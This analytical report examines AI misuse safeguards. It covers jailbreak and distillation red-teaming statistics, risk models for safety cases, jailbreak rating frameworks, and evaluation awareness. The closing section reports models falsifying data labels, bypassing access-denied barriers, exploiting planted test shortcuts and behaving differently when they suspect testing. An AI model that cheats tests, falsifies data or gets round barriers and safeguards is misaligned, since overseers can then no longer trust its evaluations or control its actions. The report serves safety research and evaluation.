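One of the model's other safeguards, which protects against distillation, became much stronger. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Someone who distils Astra without permission could reproduce some of its hacking ability without its safeguards, and the model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated red-teaming that tried to extract this reasoning, adapting to the model's responses. These attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against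 GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safeguards OpenAI had updated.

Because OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran the test itself, so it doesn't show how outside attackers would fare. Still, a drop of this size in about two and a half months is hard to dismiss. It came in the same release in which resistance to jailbreaks initially fell, so safeguards don't all improve or decline together.

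### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's December 2025 trends report found a large improvement in safeguards between two leading systems, which it did not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

AISI counted an attack as successful when the model complied with a high proportion of the requests it had learned to refuse. Both attacks reached similar compliance rates, so the comparison measures the difference in the effort they required.

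The two experts had different tasks, however. A publicly known attack worked against the earlier system, so the first expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying it. The later system required a new attack. If the earlier system's developer had blocked that one known attack, the time might have risen from minutes to hours without any deeper improvement. Attackers do face a 40-fold increase in effort, but much of that increase could come from blocking a known attack.

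Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He gives other comparisons that help put the 40-fold increase in context.

| What differs | Easier to attack | Harder to attack | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| Type of request (same model) | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biology | 30 |
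| Company (recent models) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Access | open weights | closed model | 15 |

At a single point in time, the time needed could differ tenfold between companies. If the earlier system in AISI's comparison came from a company with weak safeguards and the later one from a company with strong ones, that difference might account for a factor of 10 in the increase, leaving about a fourfold improvement over time. If both came from the same company, the whole increase would reflect changes in that company's safeguards. AISI does not name the companies, so it is impossible to tell which case is closer to the truth.

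Comparing two systems also can't establish a rate of improvement. If the time needed for a universal jailbreak for biology had kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would have reached about 290 hours six months later and well over a year of nonstop work six months after that. It would be unreasonable to expect this, because removing the easiest weaknesses produces a large gain once, and later gains may be much harder to obtain.

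Attackers improve as well. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. The seven hours is therefore how long a team with two years of practice needed. A less experienced team might have needed far longer, so the 40-fold figure may understate how much stronger the safeguards became. But unchanged safeguards can also become easier to beat as attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For someone with such a tool, hours of expert work may no longer be the main obstacle.

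AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It reports that these jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it, so the experts lost little of the model's ability by bypassing its safeguards. A novice would probably need far longer to develop such an attack, though not to copy a published one.

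These two findings are compatible. Safeguards that take seven hours to beat will stop people who give up after an afternoon or lack the skill, but not a determined expert. How much this reduces the danger depends on which of these groups is more likely to cause harm. As of late November 2026, AISI's list of publications had no second edition of the trends report, so the comparison has no direct update.

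### From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra

OpenAI's figures for hacking cover a shorter interval, the two months between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Refusals on OpenAI's jailbreak tests rose from 59% to 91.5%, so the share of requests the model failed to refuse fell almost fivefold.

OpenAI attributes this to new training techniques. It says it concentrated on the filters around the model for GPT-5.6, then invested more in the model's own refusals for Astra. The comparison therefore measures the layer the company had just worked on, and the complete system probably improved less.

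The result also depends on how OpenAI chose the jailbreaks. If it collected many of them because they had worked against Sol or earlier models, Sol was bound to do badly on them. The refusal rate alone can't show whether this happened, but OpenAI also ran new rounds of red-teaming in addition to repeating old attacks, which is the right way to check.

Release documents often call a model's safeguards the developer's "most robust yet", which is a weaker claim than it sounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the phrase for the safeguards of GPT-5.6, and two months later the company published the 59% refusal rate for Sol. The two claims are consistent, because the phrase covered the full set of safeguards and the percentage covered only the model's refusals. But a model can have its developer's best safeguards so far and still answer two in five of the jailbreak requests that reach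 it.

Hacking ability rose over the same two months. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking tasks, Irregular measured an average success rate of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. In its tests on real products, success on Hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%. A malicious user was therefore less likely to get an answer from Astra than from Sol, but could do more with Astra's help if they got one.

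Astra's successor then lost some of the improvement, at least until OpenAI adjusted the model. Between July and November, jailbreak resistance in OpenAI's models rose and then partly fell, while hacking ability mostly rose. A new training technique doesn't permanently secure later models, because each round of training can weaken what the previous round achieved.

GPT-6.2 Astra also costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for the same amount of text, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Someone searching for a jailbreak by trial and error can therefore make 25% more attempts for the same money.

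### Are more capable models safer by default?

Safeguards would keep pace automatically if more capable models resisted jailbreaks better without special effort. This is plausible because a model that understands a situation better should more easily recognise a harmful request in disguise. Davies recalls that people expected this when he entered the field.

AISI tested the idea with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants attacked AI models in a variety of situations. AISI measured how often a selection of their attacks succeeded against each model, then compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

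The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation, which is the square root of R², was about 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but Davies notes that the gains were small compared with the 40-fold increase between the two systems in the biology test. The weak trend might be due to chance, because a correlation of 0.31 meets the usual standard of statistical significance only with about 40 models or more.

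The comparison also can't isolate the effect of capability, because companies that can afford to train the most capable models can usually afford more safety work too. Some of the upward trend could therefore come from spending, and capability itself would then contribute even less than the correlation suggests. But a few very capable models with neglected safeguards could also hide a real benefit of capability. Researchers could separate the effect of capability from that of safety spending by giving models of different sizes the same safety training and attacking them all the same way.

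GPQA is also only one measure of capability, and Davies calls it flawed. A model might become better at science questions without becoming better at detecting a user's intentions. The result is good evidence against the claim that any increase in capability will make a model safer, but it doesn't rule out that some particular skill would help.

Greater capability could even make safeguards less effective. Filters are often smaller and less capable than the model they protect. AISI points out that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it, because the model may be able to interpret an exchange that the filter can't.

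Other measures of safety do rise with capability. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

Their finding is consistent with AISI's. If a safety benchmark mostly measures knowledge or reasoning, a more capable model will score higher on it even if its developer did no safety work. The success rate of skilled attackers depends much less on the model's capability. A developer is therefore less likely to improve it by accident, and an improvement is better evidence that the safeguards have become stronger.

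### Protection follows investment

Capability explains little of why some systems take hours to beat and others take minutes. AISI concludes that the main cause is how much effort and money companies put into building, testing and deploying defences.

The clearest support comes from comparing different requests to the same model. In Davies's example, a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. General capability can't explain the difference because it was the same in both tests. The developer had trained the model and built filters specifically to prevent biological misuse.

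Biology may also be easier to defend. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a dangerous pathogen, whereas security professionals need much of the same help as criminals. AISI notes that developers can protect a field more easily when it has fewer harmless uses. The same investment might therefore provide less protection against hacking. Safeguards within biology were also uneven, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

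The later history of hacking safeguards is consistent with AISI's argument. In February 2026, OpenAI began treating its models as High in hacking, a level that required stronger protections under its framework. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower one to judge which replies to block. It also reserved some of the most sensitive help for customers whose identity it had checked.

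AISI needed six hours to beat these safeguards, while Davies needed 10 minutes for requests outside biology a few months earlier. Those figures come from different models and different kinds of request, so the ratio between them means little. But six hours is close to the time needed to beat the best-protected biology systems in 2025. Hacking safeguards seem to have improved after OpenAI's framework made them a condition of release.

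This also suggests a weakness in using thresholds to direct investment. If a company strengthens its safeguards in a field only when a model approaches that field's threshold, the field will be poorly protected until then. If the model's ability there rises suddenly, the company has to build in a few months the kind of defences that took years to develop in biology.

The argument has a gap because nobody has measured investment directly. Companies don't publish what they spend on safeguards for each model, so researchers infer the effort from the defences they can see. This inference risks becoming circular if they take strong safeguards as proof of high investment. A company could also spend heavily on filters that don't work. A better test would record the staff time and computing power that went into each safeguard and check whether those amounts predict how long experts need to beat it.

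### Differences between developers in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a more recent comparison of companies. Gray Swan runs the same private tests on each new model and publishes the results. It has tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models with single-message and multi-message jailbreaks, many of them from its public competitions. The main score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

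The report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon is dated 18 November 2026, one day after the report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini and 1.4% of the time against Astra. Gemini's rate for biological weapons was similar, at 6.2%.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts for an even chance of getting past Gemini's chemical safeguards and about 50 for Astra's. Someone with an automated program could easily make that many, unless the developer noticed the failed attempts and closed the account. Someone who already knew an attack that works reliably would need only one attempt against either model.

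This gap between two new models from leading companies is smaller than the one FAR.AI found earlier in the year, when it found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. The contrast fits AISI's finding that models of the same generation can differ greatly in how well their developers protect them, but it doesn't establish that companies are converging, because the two studies measured different things.

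Astra's low score is compatible with OpenAI's report that the model had lost some of its resistance to jailbreaks, because OpenAI was comparing it with GPT-6 Astra, while Gray Swan's figures compare it with a competitor. OpenAI had also adjusted the model's refusals before release, and companies can refuse broadly on chemical weapons without turning away many customers.

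## How can ability and safeguard strength be put on one scale?

A capability score and a jailbreak time may both be in hours, but the difference between them doesn't measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. For example, GPT-5.5 once completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak the model. The difference is 14 hours, but an attacker spends the six hours only once, so attacking ten such networks would save 194 hours if the jailbreak kept working and the model kept succeeding. Someone who could never have carried out the attack alone would gain a chance of success rather than save time.

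An attacker's chance of success is a better common unit, because a model's ability raises it and safeguards lower it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) urges the field to include real-world impact in its risk assessments or acknowledge their limits. But including real-world impact requires assumptions about attackers that no test of the model can supply.

### Expected uplift

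The simplest calculation multiplies the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards by how much the model then helps:

added risk = q × (p_model − p_alone)

Here q is the chance of getting past the safeguards, p_model is the chance of causing the harm with the unguarded model, and p_alone is the chance without the model. The difference in brackets is the gain, which uplift trials are meant to measure. The formula assumes that an attacker who fails to get past the safeguards is no better off than without the model.

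The following numbers are invented:

| | Generation A | Generation B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 2% | 2% |
| Success with the unguarded model | 5% | 40% |
| Gain | 3 points | 38 points |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards (q) | 90% | 20% |
| Added risk | 2.7 points | 7.6 points |

Generation B's safeguards are 4.5 times as good by this measure, but the added risk nearly tripled because the gain rose almost 13-fold. The developer would have had to reduce q to about 7% to keep the added risk at 2.7 points.

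The gap narrows only if q falls by a larger factor than the gain rises. If the gain doubles every four months, q has to halve in less than four months. The gain can't keep doubling, since in the example it can never exceed 98 points. Once an unguarded model almost guarantees success, any further improvement in safeguards reduces the added risk per attempt. Total harm could still grow if attacks became cheaper and therefore more frequent, or if each one did more damage.

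The gain can also jump within one generation, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If the gain on a task goes from zero to nearly its maximum, only a perfect safeguard can stop the added risk on that task from rising.

Real figures for the same two models show that whether added risk rises or falls from Sol to Astra can depend on whether q covers one jailbreak attempt or several. Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's jailbreak requests and Astra 8.5%, while their success rates on Irregular's long hacking tasks were 27% and 59%. If these are the values of q and p_model, and attackers would never succeed without a model, the added risk falls from 11 percentage points for Sol to 5 for Astra. But if each attacker makes ten independent jailbreak attempts, q becomes 99% for Sol and 59% for Astra, and the added risk rises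 from 27 points to 35.

The result reverses at seven attempts. Neither version is a real risk estimate, because repeated attempts aren't independent and the refusal figures leave out OpenAI's filters. Still, someone could use the same test results to argue that the gap had narrowed or widened, depending on how many attempts they assume the attacker makes.

A single value of q also hides differences between attackers. Suppose half of Generation B's attackers are experienced. They get past the safeguards 38% of the time and gain 60 points from the model when they do. The other half are novices, who get past 2% of the time and gain 16 points. The averages are still 20% and 38 points, but the added risk is 11.6 points instead of 7.6, because the attackers who gain most are also the most likely to get through. Evaluators therefore need to estimate q and the gain for the same group of people. In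 practice, one estimate usually comes from expert red-teamers and the other from trials with novices.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could make a safety case with numbers. They ask how much time an attacker loses getting past the safeguards, rather than whether the attacker gets past them. An attacker who loses enough time may give up, or make less progress before giving up.

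The developer first has specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps an attacker would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent to requests answered. The developer doesn't ban accounts during the main test, because bans would leave the red-teamers little time to find jailbreaks. A separate team estimates how long each ban would have delayed them, and the developer adds that time to the hours spent.

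Other specialists estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a success does (D) and how long attackers persist before they give up. If f(t) is the distribution of that time and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, the yearly risk is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds. To find p(t) for the guarded model, Clymer and colleagues shift the curve for the unguarded one:

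p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unguarded model, and E(r) is the number of days it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. An attacker who needs answers to r requests spends r/Q days on the project and E(r) more days on jailbreaking. This attacker has the same chance of success as someone who spent only r/Q days with the unguarded model.

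Suppose, with invented numbers again, that safeguards triple the time everything takes:

| Days spent | Success alone | With the unguarded model | With the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 30 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 60 | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| 90 | 3% | 30% | 5% |
| 180 | 5% | 40% | 20% |

A person working for 90 days with the guarded model achieves as much as one working for 30 days with the unguarded model. If ten people make an attempt each year, and half of them give up after 30 days and half after 90, the expected number of successes a year is 0.2 without the model, 1.75 with the unguarded model and 0.3 with the guarded one. The safeguards therefore reduce the added risk from 1.55 expected successes a year to 0.1, or by about 94%. In the simpler formula, q would be about 6%.

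### How many attackers, how patient, and how fast the patch

The number of attackers is probably the hardest input to estimate, since large-scale attacks are rare and the people who plan them can't be reliably surveyed. The estimated risk is proportional to this number, so if the number is off by a factor of ten, the risk estimate is too. This makes it hard for a developer to show that its model stays below an absolute limit. Comparing two models is easier because, if the same people would attack with either, the number of attackers and the damage per success cancel out.

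The number of attempts doesn't cancel if the model changes how many people try. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, even after a universal jailbreak becomes public. But a jailbreak that anyone can copy might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

The example also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to argue separately that the model adds no serious risk in other ways. That would be hard to argue for a model at OpenAI's Critical level in hacking, because such a model could also help skilled groups.

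The estimate is even more sensitive to persistence. Suppose the patient half of the attackers in the example persist for 180 days instead of 90. With the same model and safeguards, the guarded model would add 0.75 successes a year, 7.5 times as many as before, and the safeguards would prevent about 62% of the added risk instead of 94%.

Red-team results are also least informative about patient attackers, because few testers spend months on one model. Clymer and colleagues extrapolate the red-team curves beyond the time testers spent, and recommend continuing the tests for as long as the model is in use. The extrapolation can be badly wrong if safeguards give way after many attempts. There is some reason to worry about this in the fields where safeguards are strongest. Gray Swan found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's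 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Testers also need a reason to succeed. In the example, contractors hold no shares in the company, receive a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. The developer doesn't train the safeguards on their attacks, except through the same patching process it uses for the public. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping this team but not other attackers. Even with these sensible precautions, the best of several thousand outside attackers may still be more skilled than anyone on the team.

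The third input is how quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. They simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need a long time to finish their projects, so a correction within a month would be fast enough.

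A developer that promises to patch jailbreaks could also test how well its patching works. When red-teamers find a jailbreak, the developer makes many variations of it and gives each to a different tester. If the patches stop only the original jailbreak, most of the testers will still get answers.

The simulation is much less reassuring for hacking. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a jailbreak could cause large-scale harm within days, and leave such cases as an open problem. An attacker with a model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically needed about 15 hours for AISI's hardest simulated network, could finish before the next daily update. To stop such a fast attack, the developer would have to block the jailbreak beforehand or interrupt the attack in progress.

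Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally better than having no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the inputs. A reader who thinks attackers are more patient than the developer assumed can then change that input and see whether the AI model still looks safe. If the developer publishes only the final number, it is little better than an unexplained expert opinion.

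### Rating one jailbreak at a time

Companies and governments often have to decide how to respond to a particular jailbreak before anyone can complete a full safety case. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged hacking jailbreak led the US government to shut down Claude Fable 5 in 2026, even though the jailbreak was reportedly narrow. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such jailbreaks and noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe their severity.

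In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that bypass safeguards against using models for hacking. Business Standard reports that the aim is to help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first.

The framework gives a jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

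| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of hacking |
| Ease of deployment | Needs guidance from a highly knowledgeable person | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
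| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds the results to reach an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then.

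Adding scores can be consistent with the expected-uplift formula, which multiplies a gain by a probability. In Anthropic's draft, each overall level is several times as serious as the one below. If each point on a component also multiplies the risk, adding points is equivalent to multiplying risks, just as adding the exponents in 10² × 10³ gives 10⁵.

Adding the scores requires a special rule for jailbreaks with zero capability gain. Without one, a jailbreak that gave no useful help could still rate highly because it is easy to find and use. Anthropic's draft stops scoring if the capability gain is zero, and the Forum lets capability gain limit the overall rating.

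The two ends of the Forum's gain scale use different comparisons, at least in Tom's Hardware's account. A score of 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other available tools, while a score of 3 is based on comparing it with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a model no better than those other tools seems to fit both. The emphasis on what an attacker gains suggests that it should get 0, but it would help if a later version stated this.

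The framework also rates only jailbreaks that someone has found. It gives no score to the safeguards as a whole, so it can't supply q for a model whose weaknesses are still unknown. If a company fixed a critical jailbreak within an hour while one rated medium stayed open for months, the ratings alone would not be enough to tell which did more harm. Anthropic's draft partly accounts for how long a jailbreak stays open by letting assessors raise the rating if there is no near-term fix.

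### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools an attacker has, so the same jailbreak can receive a lower rating as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone had found the flaw, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

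This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can be misleading as a measure of safety. Suppose an open-weight model appears that gives Generation B's attackers a 25% chance of success. If the closed model's safeguards stop them, they can now use the open-weight model instead of relying on their own 2% chance.

| | No open-weight alternative | With the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
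| Success if the closed model's safeguards hold | 2% | 25% |
| Attackers' overall success rate | 9.6% | 28% |
| Risk added by the closed model | 7.6 points | 3 points |
| Risk prevented by its safeguards | 30.4 points | 12 points |

The closed model now adds less than half as much risk as before, even though attackers' success rate has risen from 9.6% to 28%. Its developer could truthfully report that jailbreaks of its model had become less serious, but the rise in attackers' success matters more for public safety.

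*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends greatly on the most weakly safeguarded frontier models that attackers can reach. Besides open-weight models, these include closed models whose safeguards did poorly in FAR.AI's tests, such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perversely, a moving baseline therefore means that if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every competitor's model count as less severe.

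The baseline can affect what developers block as well as how they rate jailbreaks. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws only if other widely available models can't find them. As those models improve, more requests would fall into the category Anthropic considers low-risk. This is reasonable for one company, since blocking help that people can easily get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. But if every developer uses the others' models as its baseline, they could all loosen their safeguards without any of them appearing to add much risk.

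### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are fairly consistent, though they depend on the tests used. In December 2025, AISI put the general lag at four to eight months, based on outside data.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer simulations.

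Safeguards barely interfered with these tests, and the open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

The lag may not have continued to shrink. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, while AISI used its own tasks, so the two results don't establish that the lag grew again.

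The same lag in months also means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that the time horizon for hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures imply that open models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

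Something like this may have happened in 2026. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 and set a new standard for open-weight models, but was far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

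### Are safeguards on closed models worth a few months?

A sceptic can conclude that safeguards on a closed model only delay misuse by about half a year. AISI describes the same lag more favourably, as preparation time in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly defenders act. If they take three months on average to protect their systems, and their times follow an exponential distribution, 74% will finish within four months and 90% within seven. If they take a year on average, only 28% will finish within four months and 44% within seven, so the extra three months still leave most systems exposed.

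In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that the effect also depends on which attackers the safeguards delay. A government agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model, distil it, or buy access through an intermediary. Small organisations that need the model for defence often have none of these options. Restricting a model could therefore delay defenders more than its most dangerous users.

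Commey models this by giving each group a constant annual rate λ at which it obtains a substitute. The chance of having one after t years is then 1 − e^(−λt). With rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. Releasing the model openly at that point would give new access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Commey chose these rates as a baseline, so the results are only illustrative.

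The comparison is different for opportunists, who have almost no chance of obtaining a substitute for a restricted model, so open release would give nearly all of them something new. Even removable safeguards on an open-weight model could deter those who lack the skill or interest to remove them. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that open release is better. In his calculations, each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

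AISI's argument for preparation time also requires that defenders can use the closed model for their work. Anthropic set Fable 5's hacking filters to block more borderline requests than its earlier models' filters did, including a large share of requests it considers low-risk. This probably makes the filters harder to get past, but it slows defenders who don't have special access during the months when a head start would help them most.

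## Do models behave the same way when they are being tested?

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves roughly the same in tests as it does elsewhere. Three behaviours can break that assumption. A model may recognise a test and act more carefully than usual (evaluation awareness), which makes it look safer than it is. It may also perform below its ability (sandbagging), which makes it look less capable than it is, or get answers by breaking the test's rules (cheating), which makes it look more capable.

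These errors are most harmful when a model is near a capability threshold. Sandbagging could leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and evaluation awareness could lead a developer to wrongly conclude that the model won't misuse its abilities.

### How often models suspect a test

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought and counting the runs in which it mentions that this may be a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a share of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

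Apollo later spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in six environments that gave it opportunities for deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the very high setting was 27.7%.

In one simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because it recognised tests so often and the testers had so little time.

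That caution seems right, but the suspicions of being tested that appear in Astra's reasoning can't easily explain the difference from Sol. If half of Astra's runs in this environment contained such a suspicion, and it falsified labels only in the other half, its rate in those other runs would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. This calculation can't account for suspicions that never appeared in the reasoning.

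Awareness rates also depend heavily on the tests. Forkast reports that in an earlier round of tests, Apollo found stated awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol. That 43% is quite different from GPT-5.5's other rate, so comparing Sol's 16% with Astra's 41.1% would be misleading. OpenAI's comparison of two successive models is more useful. It found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Zvi quotes.

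### When suspicion makes a model look worse

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in real work. The test, Respecting Warnings, starts partway through a professional task, just after the model has met a barrier such as an access-denied message. The model passes if it respects the barrier and fails if it looks for a way around it. Hsu and Arnesen found comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

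Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, the reasoning included a suspicion of being tested, compared with only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

A model's guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than its suspicion that it was being tested. Models passed 46.1% of runs overall, 61.3% of those where they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction planted in material that a model reads, so a model on guard against one presumably treated the warning as a trick and carried on.

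Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment to check whether the guesses caused the difference. Telling the models they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted their performance substantially, in opposite directions.

A formula helps to separate these effects. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of test runs and a share d of real tasks. It misbehaves at rate m₁ when it suspects a test and m₀ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings:

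misbehaviour in the test − misbehaviour in real use = (a − d) × (m₁ − m₀)

The test overstates the model's safety if suspicion improves its behaviour and understates it if suspicion worsens its behaviour. At the midpoints of the ranges Infobae reports, a − d is about 56 points and the gap in behaviour is about 24. To produce that gap alone, suspicion would have to raise the failure rate by more than 40 points, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment. Wrong guesses about the test's purpose are a better explanation. Part of the gap may also come from differences between the test cases and the real ones, which the researchers could match only approximately.

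The test was still useful for comparing models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), models that scored better on it also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. The company also found that models that reasoned heavily about how they would be graded behaved better in real use than in comparable test cases. Such reasoning in a test therefore does not reliably predict bad behavior in real use, though six models are a small sample.

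Other models have behaved better when told they were being tested, which is what people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a planted shortcut, then added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had more effect than the bare statement in OpenAI's experiment.

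On peralice's wider set of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Elsewhere it seemed to exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus did, so the planted shortcuts probably made it look more honest than it is. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls the results very tentative, but they agree with an earlier finding that Hobbhahn describes: removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

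The error can run in either direction, so developers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. They have to measure its direction for each model and type of test.

### Why awareness need not mean deceit

The published rates measure how often models express a suspicion of being tested. They don't prove that a model deliberately hid anything, as Exame (2026) points out. A model may notice that a tool's responses contradict each other, or that an obstacle looks designed to provoke a particular reaction. It may then behave as it would have anyway, or take less care because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

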